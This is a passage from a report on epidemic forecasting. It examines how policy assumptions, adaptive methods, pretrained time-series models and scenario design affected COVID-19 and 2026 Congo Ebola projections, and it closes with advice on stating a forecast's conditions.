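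They ran five scenarios for each place. In the first, restrictions stayed the same. In the other four, easing restrictions raised transmission by 10 or 20 per cent, either 6 or 10 weeks after the data ended. Where cases were already climbing again, they modelled tighter restrictions instead. They used the lowest and highest of the five results as the bounds.

The actual count fell within the bounds in 27 places and outside them in 45. The projection was too low in 78 per cent of the misses. The team then tested 17 possible explanations, including testing rates, poverty, temperature and population density. They counted a policy assumption as correct if restrictions changed in the modelled direction within a month of the modelled date.

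| Policy assumption | Within bounds | Outside bounds | Share within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 26 | 49% |
| Incorrect | 2 | 19 | 10% |

The odds of success were 25 to 26 with a correct assumption and 2 to 19 with an incorrect one, an odds ratio of 9.1. Adjusting for six other factors raised the ratio to 15.04, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.20 to 208.70. No other factor was statistically significant.

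The whole interval lies above 1, so it is reasonable to conclude that a correct policy assumption helped, but how much it helped is almost unknown. The success rate with an incorrect assumption was 10 per cent. An odds ratio of 2.2 would raise it to 19 per cent, and one of 209 would raise it to 96 per cent. The interval is this wide because only two places succeeded with an incorrect assumption. If two more had done so, the unadjusted odds ratio would have dropped from 9.1 to 4.1. The other factors may also have mattered, since two of them narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and 27 successes are few for a regression with seven predictors.

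"Within bounds" is also a weak measure of success, because wider bounds contain more outcomes. New York's data ended on 7 July, so every modelled change had taken effect by 15 September and the scenarios had time to diverge. The bounds for cases diagnosed in 30 days ran from nearly zero to 0.64 per cent of the population, and the actual figure was 0.18 per cent. Paris's data ended on 24 August, and the earlier change came on 5 October and the later one on 2 November, after the projection period ended. The bounds were 0.41 to 0.52 per cent, and the actual figure was 3.70 per cent.

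This may explain why, oddly, places with older data did better in the regression. The median gap between the last data and 15 September was 70 days for successes and 43 for failures. Longer horizons normally make a projection worse, but here they also widened the bounds. A weighted interval score would have penalized New York's projection for its wide bounds.

About half of the projections missed even when the policy assumption was correct. Houdroge and colleagues suggest that restrictions had more or less effect than they assumed, or that behaviour and health services changed in ways the model did not include. They could estimate the effect of past lockdowns by fitting the model to data, but had to guess the effect of future ones.

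### The case for leaving policy out

A forecaster who adds a policy term has to predict what the government will do, when, and how strongly people will respond. An error in any of these predictions can outweigh the gain from including policy. The econometricians Jennifer Castle, Jurgen Doornik and David Hendry had published short-term forecasts of cases and deaths since March 2020. In *The Value of Robust Statistical Forecasts in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), they therefore argued for methods that don't try to predict policy but adapt quickly once its effects appear. Changes in testing, case definitions and reporting can break a trend as abruptly as a lockdown can, and an adaptive method responds to any of them without identifying the cause.

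This example illustrates the principle with methods much simpler than those the three of them used. Suppose reported cases have grown at 0.10 a day for ten weeks and then start to fall at 0.05 a day. One forecaster uses the average growth rate over the whole record, and another uses only last week's growth. The table shows by what factor each forecast for the next week is too high.

| Weeks of data since the turn | Average over whole record | Last week only |
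|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The adaptive forecast is right again after one week, while the other is still more than double the correct value after a month. But the adaptive forecast relies on a single week's growth rate, which includes that week's noise. If the noise is independent from week to week, the adaptive forecast's typical error in calm periods is about 40 per cent larger than that of a forecaster who knows the true average.

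In the first row, the two methods are equally wrong. The adaptive method recovers after a turning point but cannot predict it, and at longer horizons it repeats the same error for several weeks before recovering. Poland followed this pattern in November 2020, when forecasts were bad for one week and then good again.

The hub results mostly support Castle, Doornik and Hendry at short range. Rahmandad and colleagues found that statistical models and ensembles predicted American deaths better than most mechanistic models for the first four to five weeks, after which the mechanistic models did better. A small group of mechanistic models, whose makers reset the simulated epidemic to match the latest data before each forecast, did best on average at both short and long range. These are correlations, and the teams that reset their models may have been more careful in general.

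### Models in which policy reacts to cases

Forecasting more than a few weeks ahead requires an assumption about how people and governments will respond. Most epidemic models still hold contact patterns constant, according to *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (2026). Only three of the 26 models Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing would change during the forecast period.

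Forecasters can instead rely on the looser reading of the status quo condition. Past counts reflect how officials and the public usually react, so a model can estimate that reaction.

It also suggests why the baseline was so hard to beat for cases at three and four weeks. Rapid growth tends not to last in a population that reacts to it, because the reaction slows the spread. The baseline repeats the last count, which in effect assumes that the reaction will cancel the growth. Over a month, that can be more accurate than assuming the growth will continue.

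The simplest way to build a policy reaction into a model is to set a threshold. In its main scenario, IHME's later model brought back restrictions wherever projected deaths passed 8 per million people a day, as Rahmandad and colleagues describe. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* (2023) found that only one of the models forecasting American deaths assumed policy would change as the epidemic got worse.

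Jadbabaie and colleagues used a smooth reaction instead. Their weekly factor ρ, which multiplies the average number of infections per infected person, follows

log ρ(t) = β1·log I(t) + β2·(log I(t) − log I(t−1) − log R(0)) + β3,

where I is the weekly number of cases and R(0) is the initial number of infections per case. Both β1 and β2 are negative in the data, so high or fast-rising cases lower ρ. In a steady state cases are constant and ρ is 1, so cases settle where log I = (β2·log R(0) − β3)/β1.

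The model matched CDC's ensemble one week ahead but showed no advantage further out, where one should have appeared. The table gives r², the share of the variation in US case counts that each set of forecasts explained.

| Weeks ahead | Reaction model | CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.942 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.765 |
| 4 | −1.562 | 0.648 |

A negative r² means the forecasts were worse than guessing the average count every week. One likely reason is that errors in ρ accumulate. Each week's ρ changes the growth rate for all later weeks, so if ρ is 5 per cent too high every week, the case count is 5 per cent too high after one week and 63 per cent too high after four. Jadbabaie and colleagues present the model more as a description of behaviour than as a forecasting tool.

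The ensemble's 0.648 at four weeks looks respectable despite its poor coverage because the two figures measure different things. Over a year with enormous waves, a forecast that gets the rough level right explains much of the variation, even if it misses every turning point and its intervals are too narrow.

Rahmandad and colleagues did better at long range with a small mechanistic model called SEIRb, in which the transmission rate falls as people perceive a higher risk of death and recovers as the risk fades. It has no vaccination, variants, age groups or travel. They report informative forecasts of American deaths up to 20 weeks ahead, with accuracy comparable to the hub's best models. The comparison favours SEIRb, because its designers already knew which features had worked in the hub's first year, while the hub teams forecast in real time. The test period also ended in March 2021, before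 Delta, Omicron and mass vaccination could change how people reacted. Still, the result is the best evidence here that forecasts can hold well past the reporting lag when people's reaction to risk is stable.

### Pretrained models and EpiCastBench

By 2026 forecasters could also use pretrained time-series models, which are large neural networks trained on huge collections of varied time series that can forecast a new series with little or no further training. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2, against 13 other methods on 40 epidemic datasets. Of these, 21 cover COVID-19, 9 cover dengue, and the rest cover other diseases, including influenza, measles and tuberculosis. The forecasts were for 7, 14 and 30 days ahead with daily data, and 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead with weekly data.

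The two pretrained models had the lowest typical errors at every horizon, and their lead was clearest at the longest. Simpler machine-learning methods came close at short horizons and sometimes did better on dengue and on short series with many zeros. The other methods mostly ran with default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

The inputs do not include policy. Each dataset is a table of case counts with one column per region, so "multivariate" here means many places. A pretrained model therefore makes a policy-agnostic fit, but an unusual one, because it has learned from many series that rise and fall and may have picked up something like the usual reaction to a wave. Panja and colleagues did not test this, and it would not help with an unprecedented measure.

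Repeating the last value was the worst method in EpiCastBench at every horizon, whereas in the hubs it was hard to beat. EpiCastBench's daily data probably explain part of the difference. Many countries report few cases on Sundays, so a baseline that repeats a Sunday's count will be too low for most of the week. The hubs used weekly totals, which avoid the problem.

The test was also easier in other ways. Panja and colleagues ran it on completed historical records, without the delays and corrections that hub teams faced each week. Thirteen of the 21 COVID-19 series end in October 2022 or later, when most governments had lifted their restrictions. If the test weeks lie at the end of each series, as the paper's "fixed-origin" procedure suggests, they include few of the abrupt policy changes that made the hub models fail in November 2020. The pretrained models may also have been trained on public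 COVID-19 counts. EpiCastBench scores only single-number forecasts, so it has no coverage figures to compare with those of the hubs.

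## Ebola in Congo, 2026: curves, scenarios and the outcome so far

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that struck West Africa in 2014. Modellers again fitted curves to the case counts and made projections for different levels of isolation. Reported cases in Congo have already passed every total that one set of curves gave for January 2027, but the isolation projections are much harder to judge.

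### The epidemic and the response

Bundibugyo virus had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026, in Uganda in 2007 and in Congo in 2012. They had 131 and 62 cases, and each ended within six months, according to *Notes from the Field*, a comparison of five Ebola outbreaks. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* describes how the third was detected. On 5 May WHO received reports of an unusual cluster of severe illness and deaths in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the northeastern province of Ituri. Ten days later a laboratory found the virus in eight of 13 blood samples. By then it had probably been spreading for weeks.

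Health workers had no licensed vaccine or treatment for this ebolavirus. According to Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), 2,007 of them had received Ervebo, a vaccine against a different ebolavirus, by 6 September, but nobody knows whether it protects against this one. The response therefore relied on the same methods as in 2014.

That was enough in Uganda. The country had 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them linked to travel, and its outbreak was over by 27 August. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised Uganda's rapid control and described the epidemic's growth in Congo as a grave concern.

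Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO (2026) had reported 11,613 cases for 17 November. Only the West African epidemic was larger. The virus has reached eight provinces and is still spreading in 44 health zones, the country's local health districts.

Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, compared the August response with the levels that CDC considers necessary to end the outbreak.

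| Measure, August 2026 | Target | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts identified per case | at least 20 | 10.6 |
| Contacts followed up | over 95% | 82% |
| Suspected cases tested | over 90% | 72% |
| Confirmed deaths outside a treatment unit | 0% | 59% |
| Affected health zones with a safe-burial team | 100% | 49% |

Patients filled 64 per cent of treatment beds nationally, but some units were at 140 per cent of capacity. The other measures improved little in the autumn. Contact follow-up stayed between 79 and 84 per cent in the eight weeks before WHO's December update, and 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks after 28 October happened outside treatment centres. WHO says the response has expanded significantly, and considers rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding it further.

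### The Gompertz curve

Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, fitted four curves to Congo's confirmed cases from 14 May to 14 July, when the total rose from 8 to 2,073. They used 21 of the government's daily situation reports. The curves were the exponential, the logistic, the Richards curve and the Gompertz curve, which fitted best. Its equation is

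C(t) = K · exp(−b · exp(−rt)),

where C is again the cumulative number of cases, K is the final size and b sets how far below K the curve starts. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the daily growth rate of the total:

C′/C = r · b · exp(−rt).

The growth rate therefore decays exponentially. Here r is the speed of that decay, no longer the growth rate. The fit gave K = 3,512, b = 4.37 and r = 0.034, with t counted in days from mid-May. With these values, the growth rate halves every 20 days, from about 0.14 a day at the start to 0.019 a day on 14 July.

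Such a curve has a limited amount of growth left at any moment. The growth rates after 14 July add up to b · exp(−61r), or 0.55, so the total can rise by a factor of at most exp(0.55), or 1.73. The curve stood at 2,024 cases on that day, so its limit is about 3,500. A better or worse response after 14 July could not change this figure, because the equation has no term for the response.

### Falling growth rates and rising case numbers

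Growth slowed over those two months, measured by the cumulative total. The growth rates below come from Mwenebitu and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from their totals.

| Period | Total at end | Growth rate of total, per day | New cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–29 May | 263 | 0.184 | 32 |
| 3–8 June | 598 | 0.090 | 43 |
| 13–18 June | 933 | 0.035 | 30 |
| 23–27 June | 1,274 | 0.033 | 39 |
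| 27 June–3 July | 1,528 | 0.030 | 42 |
| 3–8 July | 1,792 | 0.032 | 53 |
| 8–14 July | 2,073 | 0.024 | 47 |

The growth rate of a cumulative total is the number of new cases divided by all the cases so far. Because that total keeps growing, the rate can fall even while the epidemic is speeding up. Between mid-June and mid-July the rate fell by about a third, from 0.035 to 0.024, although new cases rose from 30 to nearly 50 a day. Mwenebitu and colleagues warn that slower proportional growth does not show that incidence is falling.

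Two of the fitted curves nevertheless showed the epidemic past its peak. The Gompertz curve peaks at about 44 new cases a day around 26 June and falls to 38 by 14 July. The logistic curve falls to 28 by the same date. Reported new cases averaged 48 a day over the last two weeks.

The best-fitting curve, a Richards curve, had a very different final size. A Richards curve approaches the Gompertz curve as its shape parameter falls towards zero. Mwenebitu and colleagues kept the parameter at 0.01 or above to rule out biologically implausible shapes, and the best fit was exactly at that limit. When they removed the limit, the parameter fell to about −0.66, the typical error fell from 34 cases to 19, and the final size rose above 24,000. While such a curve is far below its ceiling, it behaves much like the generalized-growth curve with p = 0.34, in which new cases keep rising slowly without reaching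 a peak.

So the same 21 numbers were compatible with a final size of 3,500 or of more than 24,000. Mwenebitu and colleagues conclude that the data could not identify the final size. Early logistic fits have the same problem, but here it lasted for two months and 2,000 cases.

They also fitted the Gompertz curve to shorter stretches of data to test how well it would have forecast the count for 14 July. Forecasts made 22, 17, 11 and 6 days ahead were 27, 22, 12 and 6 per cent too low. These percentages understate the curve's errors, because most of the cases in the total had already occurred when each forecast was made. On 8 July the count was 1,792, and another 281 cases followed by 14 July. The curve had forecast 164, so it missed about 40 per cent of the new cases. The four tests share a target date and much of their data, so they are weaker evidence than four independent failures, but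 all four forecasts were too low.

### Three totals for January 2027

Mwenebitu and colleagues then gave three scenarios for 14 January 2027, six months after their data ended. The logistic curve levelled off at 2,435 cases (range 2,182 to 2,722), and the Gompertz curve reached 3,508 (range 3,049 to 4,110). In August they had put these two totals at 2,624 and 3,942. The third scenario adds a constant 47.6 cases a day, the average for the last two weeks of data, and reaches 10,839.

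*Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* reports 4,381 cases by 9 August, which is above the top of both ranges less than four weeks after the data ended. By 21 August the count was 5,458. Global.health's weekly figures imply about 10,920 cases on 7 November, so the count passed the third total in early November, about ten weeks before the date that total was projected for.

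The ranges were too narrow because they came from refitting one equation to altered data, as the intervals for Hubei in 2020 did, and every refit levels off. Mwenebitu and colleagues altered the data by shuffling its differences from the fitted curve. This treats each day's error as independent, but errors in a running total carry over from one report to the next.

Mwenebitu and colleagues presented the totals as planning scenarios and wrote that nobody should read them as upper bounds. By the time the paper appeared on 6 October, both levelling-off totals were long out of date. *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* gives 7,890 cases for 23 September. Mwenebitu and colleagues kept to their July cut-off and described the later counts as an opportunity for validation.

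Part of the rise after 14 July came from the government merging its provincial databases, which made the national count jump around 22 July. According to the situation report, the increase did not solely reflect new notifications. But the faster pace continued after the merger, and from 9 to 21 August Congo reported about 90 new cases a day, nearly twice the rate in the constant scenario.

A single national curve also hid regional differences in growth. On 14 July, 210 of the 2,073 cases were outside Ituri. By 21 August Ituri's share had fallen to 84 per cent, leaving about 870 cases elsewhere. Cases outside Ituri had therefore roughly quadrupled, while those in Ituri had multiplied by two and a half. As with AIDS in the 1980s, a curve fitted to the total mostly followed the largest outbreak and reflected little of the faster-growing ones.

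### Extending the July growth rate

A forecaster who distrusted the levelling-off could have extended the latest growth instead. The total rose from 1,406 on 30 June to 2,073 on 14 July, an exponential growth rate of 0.028 a day. Nobody published a forecast on this basis. The last column of the table continues that rate as 2,073 · exp(0.028h), where h is the number of days after 14 July, and the three columns before it evaluate the scenarios of Mwenebitu and colleagues on the same dates.

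| Date | Reported | Logistic | Gompertz | 47.6 a day | Growth of 0.028 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Aug | 4,381 | 2,370 | 2,800 | 3,310 | 4,290 |
| 21 Aug | 5,458 | 2,410 | 3,020 | 3,880 | 6,010 |
| 23 Sept | 7,890 | 2,430 | 3,340 | 5,460 | 15,100 |
| 17 Nov | 11,613 | 2,430 | 3,490 | 8,080 | 70,600 |
| 2 Dec | 12,550 | 2,430 | 3,500 | 8,790 | 107,000 |

The exponential column is the most accurate for the first five weeks and by far the least accurate after that. It is 10 per cent too high on 21 August and six times too high on 17 November.

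The exponential's good result in August was partly luck, because the database merger added older cases to the total and pushed it up towards the curve. A cumulative total can also stay close to a forecast for some time after the forecast has got the current pace wrong. By 21 August the exponential gave 168 new cases a day, while Congo was reporting about 90.

After August the reported total grew almost in a straight line. New cases averaged 74 a day from 21 August to 23 September, 68 a day from then to 17 November, and 62 a day to 2 December. This explains why the crudest scenario, which assumed a constant number of cases a day, did best over four months, although its daily number was too low and left it 30 per cent too low in mid-November. The COVID-19 forecast hubs used a similar rule as their baseline.

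An epidemic's total case count may grow in a straight line because people's reactions to the outbreak hold new cases at a steady level, as in Jadbabaie's model of COVID-19. Each patient then infects about one other person, which is enough to keep the epidemic going indefinitely.

A less reassuring possibility is that the system for counting cases has reached its limit. Congo tested only 72 per cent of validated alerts in August, and 24 per cent of tests were positive. If laboratories and investigators can confirm only so many patients a day, the count will rise in a straight line however fast the virus is spreading. Death counts can't show which explanation is right, because they include only laboratory-confirmed cases. Both explanations could be partly true.

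If Congo kept confirming about 62 cases a day, its latest pace, it would have around 15,200 confirmed cases on 14 January. That projection assumes the response, people's behaviour and the capacity to count cases stay as they were in late November.

### CDC's scenarios of 5 June

CDC published probabilities for Congo, whereas its 2014 projection for West Africa had become famous for one very large number. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) released the Congo scenarios in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* on 5 June, when the country had a few hundred confirmed cases.

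They used a *branching process*, a mechanistic model that builds an epidemic one infection at a time. Each run starts with one person who has caught the virus from an animal. That person infects a random number of others, R0 on average, at random intervals. Each of them does the same, until the chain dies out or the run reaches 5,000 deaths. Two runs with identical settings can end very differently, because a few unlucky infections early on make a large difference later. The model therefore produces a collection of possible epidemics instead of the single path with a band around it that a fitted curve gives.

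Mooring and colleagues then kept only the runs that resembled the real outbreak, meaning those with a first death by 24 April and a given number of deaths by 24 May. The true number of deaths was unknown, as the government had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected, so the team repeated the exercise for 50, 100 and 200 deaths and collected 500 qualifying runs each time. The likely date of the first infection was around 19 February in the runs for 50 deaths, 8 February for 100 and 29 January for 200.

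In every run, they isolated a fixed share of patients (20, 50, 70 or 95 per cent) from 24 May, on average two days after symptoms began. They assumed that isolated patients infected nobody and that those who died were buried safely. The runs continued to 22 August.

The median R0 in the runs calibrated to 50 deaths was 2.51. If isolation were immediate, it would cut the average number of infections per patient to 2.51 × (1 − share isolated), shown in the second column below. The two-day delay would make the actual values somewhat higher.

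| Patients isolated | Infections per patient, if isolation were immediate | Runs with 20,000 cases or more by 22 August |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0% |

The epidemic shrinks once isolation exceeds 1 − 1/2.51, or about 60 per cent. At 20 per cent isolation, 85 per cent of runs reached 10,000 cases, compared with 6 per cent of runs at 70 per cent isolation.

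Starting with more deaths had much the same effect as responding later. With 200 deaths by 24 May, 42 per cent of runs reached 10,000 cases even when 70 per cent of patients were isolated. With 100 deaths and 20 per cent isolation, 76 per cent of runs reached 20,000 cases. The figures that drew the most attention came from the calibration to 50 deaths, the mildest of the three.

R0 also mattered. With 50 deaths and 70 per cent isolation, 20 per cent of runs with an above-median R0 reached 2,000 deaths, while none with a below-median R0 did.

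Mooring and colleagues did not say which level of isolation they expected, so their projections are conditional on the level of isolation. WFTV's headline was that the outbreak "could reach 20,000 cases", with no mention of isolation.

### The dispute over R0

ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) reviewed the scenarios on 17 June and suggested they might be too high. ECDC mainly objected to the R0 of 2.51. An analysis of the 2012 outbreak of the same virus in Congo had put R0 at 1.37, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.85 to 2.02. ECDC also thought the method suits the early weeks of an outbreak and may overestimate cases over longer periods.

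Health workers must prevent about 60 per cent of infections to stop the outbreak growing if R0 is 2.51, but only 27 per cent if it is 1.37.

The objection is reasonable but not decisive. The 2012 outbreak had 62 cases in a single health zone, which is little data for estimating R0. Epiforecasts, a group that includes modellers from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, put R0 for the 2026 epidemic between 1.29 and 3.06, a range that contains both numbers. Mooring and colleagues themselves named the uncertainty in R0 as a limitation. They also pointed out that their results did not depend on an unusually contagious virus. The outbreak was already large when doctors recognized it, and that alone made a large epidemic likely.

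### Estimates of the epidemic's true size

Most other modelling groups tried to estimate how many people already had the disease. A projection has to start from that number, so an error in it carries through to every later week.

McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), a team from Imperial College London, WHO and Congolese and Ugandan institutions, estimated that there had been 400 to 900 cases in Congo by 20 May, and could not rule out more than 1,000. At the time, laboratories had confirmed eight cases, and there were 516 suspected cases.

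They reached their estimate in two ways. The first used the two travellers from Ituri who had tested positive in Uganda. If one knows how many people make that journey, one can estimate how many infections in Ituri would lead to two exported cases. The second used the 131 suspected deaths. Dividing by the share of patients who die gives the number of people who had fallen ill early enough to have died by now. To get the current total, one has to add the growth in cases since then.

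At the 32 per cent fatality rate of the 2007 outbreak, for example, 131 deaths correspond to about 410 cases. If patients died ten days after falling ill and cases doubled every two weeks, there would be about 670 cases by 20 May. The two methods use different data, so their agreement gives the estimates some support. Both still depend on rough inputs, since nobody knew the true fatality rate of this outbreak or how many people crossed the border informally.

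By 13 June Epiforecasts was estimating 2,321 to 8,011 infections, 3.0 to 10.2 times the 782 confirmed cases. In August Yap Boum of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, said health workers were finding and reporting only 30 to 40 per cent of cases, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*. One reason is that this form of Ebola often looks milder than others and is harder to tell apart from common illnesses.

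### Which scenario came true?

On 22 August, the last day of CDC's scenarios, Congo had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, the European clinical microbiology society. At first sight this looks like the scenario with 70 per cent isolation, in which nearly all runs stayed below 10,000 cases.

The case count is typical of the scenario with 70 per cent isolation, but the death toll falls in the worst tenth of its runs. In that scenario, calibrated to 50 deaths, 90 per cent of runs had fewer than 2,000 deaths by 22 August. The likely reason is that 48 per cent of Congo's confirmed patients had died, against 32 per cent of cases in the 2007 outbreak. Mild cases were probably missed more often than fatal ones.

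The model simulates all cases, not just those a laboratory would have confirmed, so its totals are not comparable with the confirmed count. If Boum is right that only 30 to 40 per cent of cases are confirmed, the 5,514 confirmed cases imply 14,000 to 18,000 real ones. Totals between 10,000 and 20,000 occurred in 20 per cent of the runs with 20 per cent isolation, but in only 5 per cent of those with 70 per cent isolation. The corrected total therefore suggests much poorer isolation than the confirmed count does. But Boum's estimate is a rough expert judgement, and a slightly lower percentage would put the true total above 20,000.

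The share of patients isolated promptly would settle this, but Kabasele and colleagues, writing for CDC in the same journal as Mooring and colleagues, had no current figure for it. The closest indicator is that 59 per cent of confirmed deaths happened outside a treatment unit. So at most 41 per cent of those who died were in a unit at the end, and some of them will have arrived late. This makes 70 per cent isolation hard to believe, unless survivors reached treatment far more often than those who died.

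The epidemic followed none of the four scenarios exactly. The model assumed that a constant share of patients would be isolated for 90 days from 24 May, nine days after the declaration, while real isolation capacity grew over months and differed between health zones.

The scenarios also left out changes in behaviour. Mooring and colleagues acknowledged that people might avoid contact with the sick, as Liberians seem to have done in 2014, and that this could limit the outbreak. If isolation was poor but people avoided the sick, the model's forecast for poor isolation would be too high even with the correct R0.

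Telling these explanations apart would require better data. The counts reflect the average number of infections per patient, which is the product of R0, the share of patients not isolated and the effect of caution. If reporting has been steady, that product has been close to 1 since late August. An R0 of 2.51 with 60 per cent isolation gives about 1, as does an R0 of 1.37 with 27 per cent isolation, or an R0 of 2.51 with 40 per cent isolation and a one-third cut in risky contact.

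If R0 is 1.37 and 27 per cent of patients are isolated, raising isolation to 50 per cent would cut infections per patient to about 0.7 and end the epidemic fairly quickly. If R0 is 2.51 and 60 per cent of patients are already isolated, there is less room for improvement, and any loss of access to conflict areas would soon restart exponential growth.

Streicher and colleagues argue for scoring a scenario once its conditions come true, but that can't be done here yet because nobody knows which of CDC's isolation levels was closest to the truth. Mooring and colleagues warned that with low isolation the outbreak could become the second largest Ebola outbreak in history within three months. By 9 August, the 2026 count had passed that of the previous second largest, which had about 3,400 cases in eastern Congo from 2018 to 2020.

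## How to state the conditions of an outbreak forecast

CDC's Ebola scenarios of June 2026 are hard to score because nobody measured how many patients health workers isolated. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has a better record to examine. University and government modellers started it in December 2020 to project the epidemic 3 to 12 months ahead, compared with four weeks for the forecast hubs. By November 2022 they had run 16 rounds and published all but two, a practice round and one that Omicron made obsolete before its release.

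### How a round works

The organisers choose two unknowns that will shape the epidemic, such as how many people will accept a vaccine and how easily a new variant spreads. They set a low and a high level for each, which gives four scenarios. Round 14, in 2022, compared offering boosters to a restricted age group with offering them to a wider one, both with and without a new variant that partly escapes immunity. If the wider campaign prevents many more deaths in both cases, officials can choose it without waiting to learn about the variant. CDC recommended boosters for a wide age range that September, and the hub's projections directly informed the decision.

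*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) separates interventions, which a decision maker controls, from uncertainties, which nobody controls. It classes three of the hub's first 17 rounds as comparing interventions, six as crossing an intervention with an uncertainty, and eight as crossing two uncertainties. A round's class depends on the reader. In spring 2021, CDC had to decide how hard to press for masks and distancing, but a hospital manager could only prepare for the result.

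Four to nine teams take part in each round, most of them using mechanistic models. For every week and scenario, each team gives 23 points of a probability distribution for cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Results came out on average five weeks after the organisers fixed the scenarios.

The organisers then combine the teams' distributions with a *linear opinion pool*, which averages their probabilities. Suppose one model puts weekly deaths between 900 and 1,100 and another between 2,800 and 3,200. The pool gives each range half of the probability, so the pooled range runs from about 900 to 3,200 and reflects the models' disagreement. Averaging the ends of the two ranges would instead give 1,850 to 2,150, which lies outside both. From Round 4, the organisers also dropped the most extreme values before averaging.

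### Were the scenarios realistic, and were the models right?

A projection can be wrong because its scenario did not happen or because the model was wrong about what would follow from that scenario. It can also be right by luck, when the two errors cancel. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) treats errors in the scenarios separately from errors in the models.

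The evaluators checked whether reality fell between the scenarios' low and high levels. They had suitable data for 19 of the 28 pairs of levels, and reality fell between them in 14. Those 14 included all eight pairs about the virus, which covered its transmissibility, its severity and how fast immunity fades, but only six of the 11 about vaccine coverage. The hub anticipated vaccine coverage less well than the virus's traits, though the virus pairs had an easier test because the evaluators compared them with published estimates that vary among themselves.

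The evaluators could not check any of the three pairs about compliance with control measures, because they found no data detailed enough to match the scenarios. So the best-documented set of outbreak scenarios has not been tested on the type of condition that matters most for a model that leaves out policy.

In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The evaluators discarded every week after such a variant passed half of US infections, which removed 79 of the 400 projected weeks. They scored the models only on the remaining weeks, using the scenario closest to what had happened, or two scenarios when they could not choose between them.

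| Measure | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, pooled projection | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| WIS relative to repeating the last level | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| WIS relative to four-week-ahead forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Pooling roughly doubled the coverage, but about one in five outcomes still fell outside a range that should have missed only one in 20. The pooled projection did much better than assuming nothing would change, but worse than the forecast hub's four-week forecasts, though those used newer data for most of the weeks.

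It was poor at predicting changes in trend. It got the direction of the trend right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for assuming the current trend would continue, and it predicted only 24 per cent of the increases.

The Delta and Omicron rounds show why the two questions need separate answers. In Rounds 6 and 7, Delta's transmissibility was between the two levels assumed in the scenarios, yet the projections missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than in any other period. The evaluators suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people relaxed during the early-summer lull. In Rounds 11 and 12, for the first Omicron wave, the scenarios again bracketed the actual conditions, and the pooled projection scored better than the four-week forecasts for cases and hospitalizations. Early data from South Africa had helped the scenario designers,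 and behaviour stayed fairly stable.

Choosing the closest scenario afterwards favours the hub in the comparison, as the evaluators acknowledge, because ordinary forecasters get only one attempt. The closest scenario may also still be far from what happened. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the weeks and scenarios that best matched reality did not produce the best scores, which suggests that some good projections were right for the wrong reasons.

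### What a stated condition should contain

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) sets out EPIFORGE, a checklist of 19 items that 46 modellers and forecast users helped to settle by repeated voting. The items include the source and processing of the data, a justified forecast horizon, a time-stamped version of the results and a plain-language summary. Under item 8, which covers policy, modellers should state and justify any specific assumptions in their model about current and future interventions.

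That "if" leaves a gap, because someone who fits a curve to case counts may believe that the model assumes nothing about interventions, since its equation has no term for them. The checklist also has no item for the event that would make a forecast obsolete. Runge and colleagues ask designers to list the factors common to all scenarios, including behaviour and interventions, which is closer to what a curve fit needs. With only one scenario, those factors are the status quo condition.

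A forecaster should state which measures they assume will stay in force and, separately, how they assume people will behave. The assumption about measures can hold while the one about behavior fails, as in England in July 2021. The forecaster should also state the testing rules and case definition they assume, since a change in either can change case counts as much as a lockdown can.

Readers need the date of the last data as well as the date of publication. If a forecast published today uses three-week-old data, the reporting lag has already passed, so policy changes made since the data ended may already be affecting reported cases. Readers also need the forecast horizon, preferably divided into the period that new policy can hardly affect and the period that it can.

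The last item to state is the event that would void the forecast, with a threshold fixed in advance. The hub's evaluators set theirs at the point where a variant passed 50 per cent of infections, which is simple but late. Suppose a new variant grows by 6 per cent a day while the old one is flat. When the new variant makes up half of infections, the total is already growing by 3 per cent a day. At a tenth of infections, the total grows by only 0.6 per cent a day, so a 10 per cent threshold gives an earlier warning.

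Take the worked example from the start of this report, with 1,000 new cases on the forecast day, which can be 1 March. The bare forecast is "Daily cases will reach 16,445 by 29 March." A conditional version could read:

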